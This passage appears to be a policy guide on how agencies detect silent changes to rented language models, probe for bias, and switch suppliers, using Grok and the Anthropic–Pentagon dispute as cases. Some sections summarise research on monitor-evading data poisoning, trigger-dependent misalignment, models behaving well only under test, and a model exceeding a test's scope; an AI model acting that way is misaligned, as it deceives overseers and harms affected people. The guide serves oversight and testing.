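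Detection takes longer when the change is small. In the team's own tests, the system detected a new model family, a version upgrade, different serving software and rounded weights at the next check. It needed 18 checks, or three days at one check every four hours, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

### What an alarm leaves unanswered

An alarm shows that the answers have changed, and staff must then find out whether the change matters. In December 2025, the system built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Of the 37 changes found through log-probabilities, at least one was probably a harmless change in how the provider turned tokens into text. Some hosts are so unstable that alarms carry almost no information. At DeepInfra in November 2025, nearly every check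 of Kimi K2 set off an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, set off none.

Missing a real change is the more dangerous error. Log-probability tracking and B3IT would both miss a new filter that blocks questions about disability payments, or a rule that sends only questions about hacking to a weaker model, because neither change affects the reply to "x". A sensible arrangement is to run one of these cheap checks every hour and ask the model a longer set of questions about values whenever the check detects a change, as well as on a fixed schedule.

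Testing the API also gives little information about the owner's chat product. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that none of the seven providers it examined that offer both disclosed which dated version of the model its chatbot was using. Only Mistral reported chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. According to xAI, Grok's May and July failures never reached its API, so hourly tests there would have missed both. An agency whose staff use the chat product has to test it directly, usually without being able to get log-probabilities or set the temperature.

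A customer also cannot connect its baseline to the owner's published safety results. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine model owners gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one in the safety report. Such verification is technically possible for models that a host can copy. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version by a hash of its contents, so a customer can later check that it is getting the same one.

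The owner may also object to the testing. Abraham and Bucknall judge that the terms of six of the nine owners restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere explicitly forbids it, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products. An owner is unlikely to enforce such terms against a benefits agency that sends the letter "x" once an hour to check for changes, but the agency should still get permission in its contract, particularly if it plans to use the results to claim a refund.

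## Testing whether a model's values have changed

Sending a model the letter "x" every hour can reveal that it has changed, but to find out whether it now refuses more questions about disability payments, an institution has to ask it such questions. It can do this with behavioural probes, which are fixed questions that it asks repeatedly, scoring each answer for a particular value or bias. Probes take more work than the hourly check because people have to write them and a person or a second model has to judge the answers.

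### Writing the probes

The right tests depend on what the institution uses the model for. The hypothetical benefits agency would want to know whether its chatbot refuses legitimate questions, gives some applicants stricter advice than others, or stops relying on certain sources. A procurement office that uses Grok could compare its answers about SpaceX with its answers about SpaceX's competitors. Researchers focus mostly on political slant, which may matter less to either institution.

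Several probes should test whether the model favours its owner's interests. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes a test in which Claude estimated the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Each estimate would have looked reasonable by itself, and the bias appears only when someone compares answers to questions that differ in one detail. This is the main reason to write probes in pairs.

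Anthropic's public test of political bias also uses paired prompts. One pair, described in eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that the law weakens it. The scorer checks whether both answers are equally detailed and engaged.

Two answers can also differ for reasons other than bias, such as chance. To account for this, *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries and compares the differences in their answers with the differences on control pairs. Two Qwen models had the largest gaps between these two sets of differences. Much of their uneven treatment came from refusing a task, or rejecting its premise, for one country but not the other. An agency should count refusals separately from slanted answers, since they probably need different fixes.

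The wording of a question can change a model's answer. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open-weight models a well-known political quiz in 300 configurations, varying the language, instructions, answer format and order of options. The phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly shifted the models' apparent politics. Grok 4's searches for Musk's views also depended on whether the user wrote "you" or "one", so an agency that had tested only "one" would have missed the problem. Each probe needs several wordings, and the agency must use the same mix every time, or it will mistake a change in its questions for a change in the model.

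The agency then records a baseline over several days, before the public starts using the service. It should save the full answers as well as the scores, because it may later want to score them on something new. Collecting answers from the bare API, from the API with the agency's own prompt, and from the live service helps staff trace later changes. If only the live service changes, the likely causes are retrieved pages, stored answers or the agency's own filters. If all three change together, staff should suspect that the owner has changed the model.

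### How many questions to ask

Suppose a fraction *p* of the model's answers are bad. The chance that *n* independent probes all get good answers is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, that figure must be no more than 0.05, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up to a whole number. The costs below use Grok 4.7's prices and the same answer lengths as before.

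| Share of answers that are bad | Probes needed | Cost of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.17 |
| 1% | 299 | $1.79 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $17.97 |

If the agency finds nothing in 299 probes, it can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. The formula also assumes that the probes resemble the questions the public asks, so an agency that asks one question 299 times learns almost nothing about how the model answers other questions.

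The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt was easy to notice because almost any question could reveal it. If one reply in ten had mentioned "white genocide", 29 questions on any subject would probably have been enough to get at least one such reply, and Grok's account on X was answering far more people than that.

The February instruction affected only questions about who spreads misinformation. If one query in 100,000 raises that topic, an agency checking a random sample of its real traffic would need about 300,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered reply. It could find the change with a few direct questions, but only if it thought to test that topic. In February, users could read the model's reasoning and prompt, which API customers often can't do.

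Adding more random questions is a poor way to detect a narrow change. It is better to list who might want to slant the model and on which subjects. For Grok, that list would include Musk, his companies, his political allies and the newspapers he dislikes. For any model, it should include the owner's competitors and the officials who buy it.

### Setting the alarm

The agency needs an alarm threshold that chance will rarely cross, because an unchanged model may always have given a few bad answers.

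Suppose an agency tests a model by asking it 100 questions on each of 20 topics, and the model normally refuses 5% of the questions on each topic. An unchanged model will refuse 14 or more on a given topic about once in 2,000 runs. If the agency flags any topic with 14 or more refusals, the chance of at least one false alarm across the 20 topics is about 0.9% per run. If the refusal rate on one topic rises to 15%, the agency has a 65% chance of catching the change in one run and an 88% chance of catching it within two. If the rate rises to 25%, the agency will almost certainly catch it in one run.

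With only 20 questions per topic, the same rise to 15% would mean three refusals instead of one, which often happens by chance. Many small test sets probably have this weakness. The 2,000 answers cost $12 per run, or $624 a year if the agency runs the set every week. Staff would need over 33 hours a week to read them at one a minute, so most institutions will have a second model score the answers and ask staff to check the ones it flags.

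### How Grok's political answers moved

In the best-known measurement of Grok's shifts, The New York Times ran xAI's old prompts through the API with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. With the prompt of 16 May 2025, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 6 July, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents, The Decoder reported.

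By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* describes the answers as increasingly conservative from May, except just after the antisemitic posts in early July.

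Of 41 questions, Grok's answers moved to the right on at least 21 and to the left on about 14, a less lopsided split than the headlines suggested. If each of those 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, 21 or more would have moved right about 16% of the time. The division by subject and the size of some of the moves are better evidence than these counts. Grok's answer on the number of genders, for example, went from potentially infinite on 8 July to two by 11 July. Anyone who tracked only Grok's average position could have seen a small drift and missed large moves in both directions.

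Replaying old prompts isolates their effect, but detecting changes in the weights or filters as well requires a daily record of answers made at the time. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put a survey of more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and published the data. No comparable record of Grok's answers seems to exist for the summer of 2025.

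### Where the political-bias tests agree

Brookings, a think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Other groups have compared the models with each other, and each group measured something different.

*Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a July 2025 study by the software company Promptfoo, measures how far models agree with political statements. Anthropic's test measures whether models help equally with opposing requests, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. On Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Grok 4 scored 96%, both higher than Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66% (Fortune, 2025).

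*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Each model was asked to praise and criticise both subjects in five ways, which gave 1,000 paired queries. GPT-5.5 scored the answers for consistent tone and for helpfulness.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used human raters instead. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 disputed issues without knowing which model had written them. The approval scores below run from 0 to 1.

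| What the test measured | Grok | Other leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions, July 2025 | Grok 4: near neutral | All left of centre; Claude Opus 4 also near neutral |
| Equal help with opposing requests, November 2025 | Grok 4: 96% | 66% to 97% |
| The same public question set, different grader, May 2026 | Grok 4.3: 53% | 82% to 91% |
| Consistent tone and helpfulness, May 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast: 67.5%; Grok 4.3: 48.4% | 51.8% to 57.2% |
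| Approval from conservatives and liberals, May 2026 | Grok 4.1: 0.60 and 0.61 | GPT-5.4: 0.60 and 0.72; Claude Opus 4.6: 0.64 and 0.70 |

Tests show fairly consistently that most models lean left. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports research in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. The tests also show that Grok is different and that its average position is misleading. Promptfoo found Grok close to neutral overall but also the most likely to take extreme positions. Stray and colleagues found that its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation.

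Differences between model versions explain much of the apparent conflict in the results. In the consistency test, Grok 4.1 Fast scored best of the commercial models and Grok 4.3 scored worst, with the same questions and judge. Statements about whether "Grok" is biased are therefore nearly useless without a version number.

Some customers pinned Grok 4, but xAI later redirected their requests to Grok 4.3. On Anthropic's public questions, Grok 4 scored 96% and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. The two tests used different graders, which could account for some of the fall, but the newer Gemini, Claude and GPT models all scored within six points of their predecessors. A customer that ran even a few dozen paired probes each week would probably have noticed the change.

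Phan's co-author, Devin Kim, is a former xAI engineer who sued the company the following month, so readers should treat a bad result for Grok with some care. But another Grok model ranked first, which makes it very unlikely that he rigged the test, and the paper includes the topics and question templates needed to repeat the test.

Phan and colleagues also give a good reason not to rely on one overall score. Anthropic adds a prompt about even-handedness to Claude's web version but not to its API. With that prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's score for consistent tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, while its score for helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average of the two hardly changed, going from 51.8% to 51.6%. An agency that tracked only the average would have missed a prompt edit that changed how the model answered hundreds of questions.

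### Disputes over what counts as neutral

When Anthropic released its test for political bias, it acknowledged that there is no agreed way to define or measure such bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests for five faults, including one-sided coverage, personal opinions and language that inflames the user. On about 500 prompts, the GPT-5 models scored around 30% better than earlier ones. But even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't get perfect scores.

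OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor guide to how often bias appears in the ones that do. The evaluation also leaves out web search and the choice of sources, which February's instruction to Grok affected.

Stray and colleagues propose a definition that is easier to test, in which a neutral answer gets as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal. An answer with one short paragraph from each side did best on 60% of the issues, and conservatives and liberals gave it almost the same average score (0.68 and 0.69). The definition suits disputes over values, such as carbon taxes, the only kind they studied. It would be a bad standard for America.gov's answer about the 2020 election, because an accurate answer may displease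 one side more.

The choice of pairs also involves political judgments. Phan and colleagues match Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. A model that criticises Fuentes more harshly than Piker loses points for inconsistency, though many people would consider the difference justified.

An agency can detect a change without first defining neutrality. Its staff can approve a set of baseline answers, publish their reasons, and measure how far the model's later answers depart from the baseline. This doesn't help if the baseline itself was slanted, so someone outside the agency should review it once.

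### Narrow training with broad effects

In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In the standard example, a model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

Researchers are still studying why this happens. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises one explanation, from Soligo and colleagues, that behaving badly in general is an easier and more stable solution for the model to learn than behaving badly on only one task. If that's right, fine-tuning that teaches a model to distrust certain newspapers could also affect its medical advice. Nobody has shown that ordinary political fine-tuning does this, and the experiments mostly use deliberately bad data. But an agency that tested only how the model treats those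 newspapers would miss any change in its medical advice.

Probes are needed even when the training data has been screened. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned without setting off a monitor. The monitor resembled those that Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against it. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

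The game deliberately favoured the attackers by letting them practise against the owner's monitor, which few real attackers can do, and Anthropic has other defences. Still, an owner could honestly report that its new training data had passed every check and then release a model with altered values.

In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, each with a prompt saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, about as often as before this training. When they diluted the same examples with clean ones, so that only 20% of the data was bad, the rate rose to 16% under the cheating prompt but didn't rise under an ordinary assistant's prompt.

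A tester who used only the ordinary prompt would have passed that model. An agency cannot try every trigger, but it can at least run its probes with its own service's prompt, because a trigger in that prompt would affect everyone who uses the service.

In a sensible probe set, therefore, perhaps a quarter of the questions cover subjects where nobody suspects a change, such as medical advice, small loans, cooking or jokes. Most of these questions will never reveal a change, but the agency shouldn't drop them for that reason.

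### Errors by the scoring model

If the agency uses a second model to score answers, that model will make mistakes too. If it recognises only 80% of bad answers, the agency needs 373 probes instead of 299 to have the same chance of detecting a 1% rate of bad answers. If it also wrongly flags 2% of good answers, a run of 299 probes will produce about six false flags and two true ones, which staff can read in a few minutes. Bad answers that the scorer passes are a bigger problem, and the agency can estimate their number only by having people read a random sample of the answers the scorer approved.

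Scorers can disagree because they interpret the task differently. Anthropic graded its political test with Claude and checked 250 prompts with GPT-5. The two disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A scorer that does this could give good marks to an agency's chatbot that had begun politely dodging questions.

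Phan and colleagues also found that models used as judges differ in how much unevenness they count as bias, though other leading judges ranked the tested models in the same order. An agency should therefore compare scores only from the same judge. The judge and the model under test should have different owners, so that a single company can't change both at once.

The scorer can change too. An agency can prevent this by running an open-weight scorer on its own machine. A cheaper precaution is to mix 50 saved baseline answers into every run. Those answers never change, so if their scores move more than usual, the scorer has changed.

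### Questions that the owner or the model recognises

An owner that knows the probes can train its model to pass them. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) demonstrates an extreme case, in which models are trained to behave well on tests but become misaligned after a single harmless update. The paper does not claim that this is common in ordinary training. But it shows that a good result before an update does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards, so the agency has to run its probes again after every update.

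The model may also behave better when it recognises a test, even if nobody trained it on the questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes, among other limitations, that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model would probably recognise "Who won the 2020 election?" as a test, because owners and journalists ask it constantly.

The best way to disguise a test is to use real questions. Stray and colleagues took theirs from Reddit and found that answers to angry or loaded questions got lower approval than answers to neutral ones. OpenAI found little bias on neutral prompts and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. A neutrally worded questionnaire will therefore make a model look better than it is. The benefits agency could take real complaints, remove personal details, and send them through the live service among its normal traffic.

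It should also replace about a fifth of the probes every month and use the rest to follow the trend. If the model does clearly better on old probes than on new ones of the same kind, someone may have trained the model on the old ones.

### Who should run the tests

The owner can test a new version before anybody else sees it and can stop the release, but it also has an interest in good results. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released its flattering update, and Kim says that xAI dismissed him after he reported racial bias. Stray and colleagues complain that the companies' own political tests are opaque. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by publishing its questions, which allowed Phan and colleagues to run them with a grader that Anthropic didn't choose.

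A public body can get access that ordinary customers can't. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model exceeded the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic published it alongside a separate report from the institute, so readers can compare the two. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, so the episode also shows the risk of testing a model that way.

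Government testers are less suitable for political questions. GSA has the right to test models for ideological content, but it also runs America.gov for an administration that may dislike some accurate answers. A tester should be independent of both the model's owner and the officials whom the answers might embarrass.

Several agencies or firms would avoid much duplication by paying together for a shared testing service. It could keep a daily public record of each major model's answers and keep some test questions private. If 50 agencies split a bill of $500,000 a year, each would pay $10,000, much less than one tester's salary. The service should take no money from model owners, and its members should agree in advance that it will publish bad results. Its weakness is that it would test the model without each member's prompt and documents.

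Only the institution can test the service its users get, so it has to do some of the testing itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a free tool called Bloom that reduces the work by generating test questions for a chosen behaviour, though an agency that rents Claude, which Anthropic makes, might prefer to write its own. An agency that can manage only one arrangement should run a small set of test questions itself every week, and have an outside group write a fifth of them and keep those secret from the model's owner and the agency's leadership.

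## Switching models after a harmful change

Suppose the benefits agency's weekly probes show that its chatbot now refuses 25% of questions about disability payments, up from 5%. Staff have to confirm the change, keep it from reaching more people, replace the chatbot, find the people who got bad answers, and decide when to go back to it. The first two steps should take hours. The others can take from a day to several months, depending mostly on what the agency prepared beforehand.

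### From the alarm to the return

To confirm the change, staff should ask another 100 questions on the topic and read the answers, which takes one person under two hours at a minute per answer. They should also send the same questions to the API without the agency's prompt or documents, to see whether those are at fault. They shouldn't wait for the owner to explain, since xAI took almost two days to explain the May 2025 edit to Grok and four days to explain the July failure.

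The agency should next switch off as little as is safe. If the change affects only disability questions, staff can answer those themselves and leave the chatbot running for everything else. Answering 400 such questions a day at five minutes each would take about 33 hours of staff time, or four to five people. If staff can't tell how far the change extends, they should switch off the whole chatbot. An AI agent should immediately lose its permission to send letters or alter records, though it can go on drafting. Whoever is on duty, even at night, needs the authority to impose these restrictions, and the contract should already give the agency the right to suspend the service.

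The more precisely staff can date the change, the less time the review takes. Weekly probes can only place the change within the past seven days, which leaves 2,800 disability answers to read, or 93 hours of work at two minutes each. If an hourly detector also raised an alarm, staff may have only a day's answers to read. They can then correct the affected cases. The agency may not know who used a public chatbot, in which case a notice on its website may be the best it can do.

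Returning to a repaired model too early is risky. A customer that returned to Grok after xAI's first fix in July 2025 would soon have faced several more changes. A cautious agency would wait until two weekly test runs showed no problems on any topic, then send 5% of its traffic to the repaired model for a week.

### The order to stop using Claude

The best public evidence on how long switching models takes comes from a switch caused by a dispute between a buyer and an owner, not by a change to the model's values. The Department of War and Anthropic disagreed over what the department could use Claude for.

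The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War began. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months for departments such as the Department of War. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk.

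Judge Rita Lin blocked these measures on 26 March. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) still left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 27 August she made the block permanent, ruling that the administration had punished Anthropic for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*).

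On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a separate Pentagon exclusion made under a different law (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

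The government argued that Anthropic might change Claude's values in future. It first suggested that the company could alter or shut off a model during a military operation, and later relied on the risk that Anthropic would slip its own moral and policy judgments into a new version. Lin noted that deployed Claude models are static and that the department tests each new one before using it. The appeals court was less reassured because, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both points are sound, since a department that freezes its current model will still have to adopt a new version eventually.

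### How long the agencies took

| Organisation | What it did | Time from the order |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Removed Claude from USAi | Same day |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Disabled Claude; staff still had ChatGPT and Gemini | Hours |
| State Department | Moved its chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1 | Days |
| Treasury | Ended all use of Claude | One week |
| Pentagon | Moved classified work to other models | About seven months, as officials expected in September |

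HHS was well prepared, with two other chatbots already running, but its staff still lost saved chats and code. In The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026), one HHS leader complained that "there was no spin-down time." A second supplier replaces the tool but not the work stored in the old one, so an institution should regularly copy its prompts, conversations and code elsewhere.

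The State Department switched quickly, but to an older model. GPT-4.1's training data stopped in May 2024, 13 months before Claude's, according to Defense One (2026). Geo News' *US State Department switches to OpenAI* cited a staff memo that said StateChat would use GPT-4.1 "for now". OpenAI plans to shut down that model's snapshots in January 2027, so if StateChat still uses one, the department will soon have to switch again.

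The Pentagon had the hardest switch to make. Even before the order, an official conceded that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because rival companies were behind in specialised government uses (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The department was still testing replacements in June (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Its own 180-day deadline ran out in early September, and on 11 September it expected to finish by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The switch could probably be done in less than seven months, since the department had permission to take six and was still negotiating with Anthropic on 4 March.

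The uncertainty also raised contractors' costs. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Others spent the spring preparing to switch while waiting to learn whether they had to. An industry source called this a "dual-track approach" in The Hill's *White House, Pentagon drift apart on Anthropic fight* (2026). Lawyers expected some contractors to bill the government for the extra work. Nobody seems to have published the total cost.

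GSA restored Claude on 3 April, five weeks after removing it. An agency that had deleted its Claude prompts and test results in March would have had to rebuild them. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA signed a new agreement on 27 October that gives agencies 40% off Claude's usage prices with no minimum purchase. The new agreement replaced a deal priced at $1 per user.

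### Four fallbacks

| Fallback | Time to switch if prepared | When it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older snapshot from the same owner | Minutes | The owner changes a shared filter or retires the snapshot, or the institution has to leave that owner | Almost none |
| Second supplier | Minutes | The second model has its own slant, or both models depend on the same cloud host | Testing and approvals |
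| Self-hosted model | Minutes, if the machines are running | The work is too hard for a weaker model | Staff and hardware |
| Staff without AI | At once for small volumes | Too many people need answers | Wages |

An older snapshot is the obvious first choice when new weights caused the problem, because the agency's prompts already work with it. An older snapshot was no help in February 2026, because the order covered everything Anthropic made.

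In June, Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after the White House barred foreign nationals from using them (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026)). The suspension apparently spared older Claude models, so switching to one of those would have been enough. A second supplier would also have helped.

Staff are the only fallback that no model owner can change, but they can't answer every query. Answering all 20,000 daily queries at five minutes each would take about 208 people working eight-hour days. An agency should therefore decide in advance which questions staff will answer and which will get only a link to the official page.

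### Why the second supplier needs a rehearsal

Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Most of the work is getting the replacement through the required security reviews and disconnecting and rebuilding each integration. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network can take months.

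Prompts don't carry over reliably either, even between versions of Grok. A prompt that keeps one company's model polite and cautious may make another company's model refuse many of the public's questions. More routine problems include a different format for search requests or a missing temperature setting.

A fallback may also refuse work that the main model accepts. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, but an agency that first discovers such refusals during an emergency has no time to wait for a fix.

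Staff habits are the least obvious problem. People who have used one model for months know which of its answers need checking. Kahn worries that after a switch they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones.

A sensible way to rehearse the switch is to send 1,000 saved questions through the whole fallback service every quarter, with its real tools and documents, and to move actual users onto it for one day a year. If America.gov's two suppliers both answer the public every day, they already provide something like this. The agency also has to run its change detector and probes on the fallback model, because that model's owner can alter it just as easily.

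### Checking answers before release

An institution can check each answer before releasing it, either during an incident or permanently for sensitive topics. Reading the agency's 20,000 daily answers at a minute each would take about 42 people, so a second model from a different owner has to do most of the checking.

Suppose this checker catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly stops 2% of good ones. On a normal day it stops 400 good answers, which take staff 20 hours to release at three minutes each. On a day with 400 altered answers, it catches 320 and misses 80. A slanted choice of sources will get past it more often than an outright refusal will.

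Users also have to wait longer. Chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it, but a checker needs the whole text first. If the model takes five seconds to write the answer and the checker takes two to check it, the user sees nothing for seven seconds. Checking only the most sensitive 10% of queries cuts false stops to about 40 a day and staff time to two hours, but misses changes on any other topic.

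Human review suits agents better, because a short delay matters less. If the agency's agent proposes 50 rejections a day and a caseworker spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take just over eight hours and applicants wait perhaps one more day. But after approving hundreds of correct rejections, the caseworker may stop reading closely. The agency can test for this by slipping in a few wrong rejections and making sure none reach applicants.

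### What a tested fallback is worth

In this invented example, the agency pays $80,000 a year to keep a second supplier ready. Testing and prompt upkeep cost $45,000, security approval $30,000, and computing and practice days $5,000. The standby model costs little because the contract has no minimum purchase.

Now suppose that each year there is a probability *p* of 10% that an outage, a bad change or an order forces the agency off its main model. Without the chatbot, a quarter of its users phone instead, at $5 a call, which costs $25,000 a day (*c*). A tested fallback takes one day to start (*d*₁), and an untested one takes *d*₀ days. The expected saving is

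$$\text{saving per year} = p \times (d_0 - d_1) \times c$$

| Days to switch without preparation | Saving per incident | Expected saving per year | Worth $80,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $50,000 | $5,000 | No |
| 30 | $725,000 | $72,500 | Not quite |
| 210 | $5,225,000 | $522,500 | Yes |

The saving depends mostly on how long an unprepared switch would take. Three days is roughly what the State Department needed, and 210 days is close to the Pentagon's seven months. Going from 3 days to 210 multiplies the saving by more than 100, while doubling the chance of an incident only doubles it. A 10 percent chance may well be too low for agencies that depend on Claude, which had two sudden interruptions in 2026, but one unusual year is weak evidence.

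Because the calculation leaves out harm to the public, it gives an unprepared agency an incentive to leave a faulty chatbot on, at the expense of the people it misinforms. Suppose 5% of the 400 altered answers a day lead to a case that staff must reopen, at $200 each. Leaving the chatbot on then costs the agency $4,000 a day, compared with $25,000 for switching it off. Blocking only the affected topic costs about $500 a day in extra calls, provided staff know which topic it is.

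An agency that can't afford the full $80,000 should pay for the security approval first, because approval is probably the slowest step in an emergency. It can then limit its rehearsals to the questions where a wrong answer could cause someone to lose a benefit.
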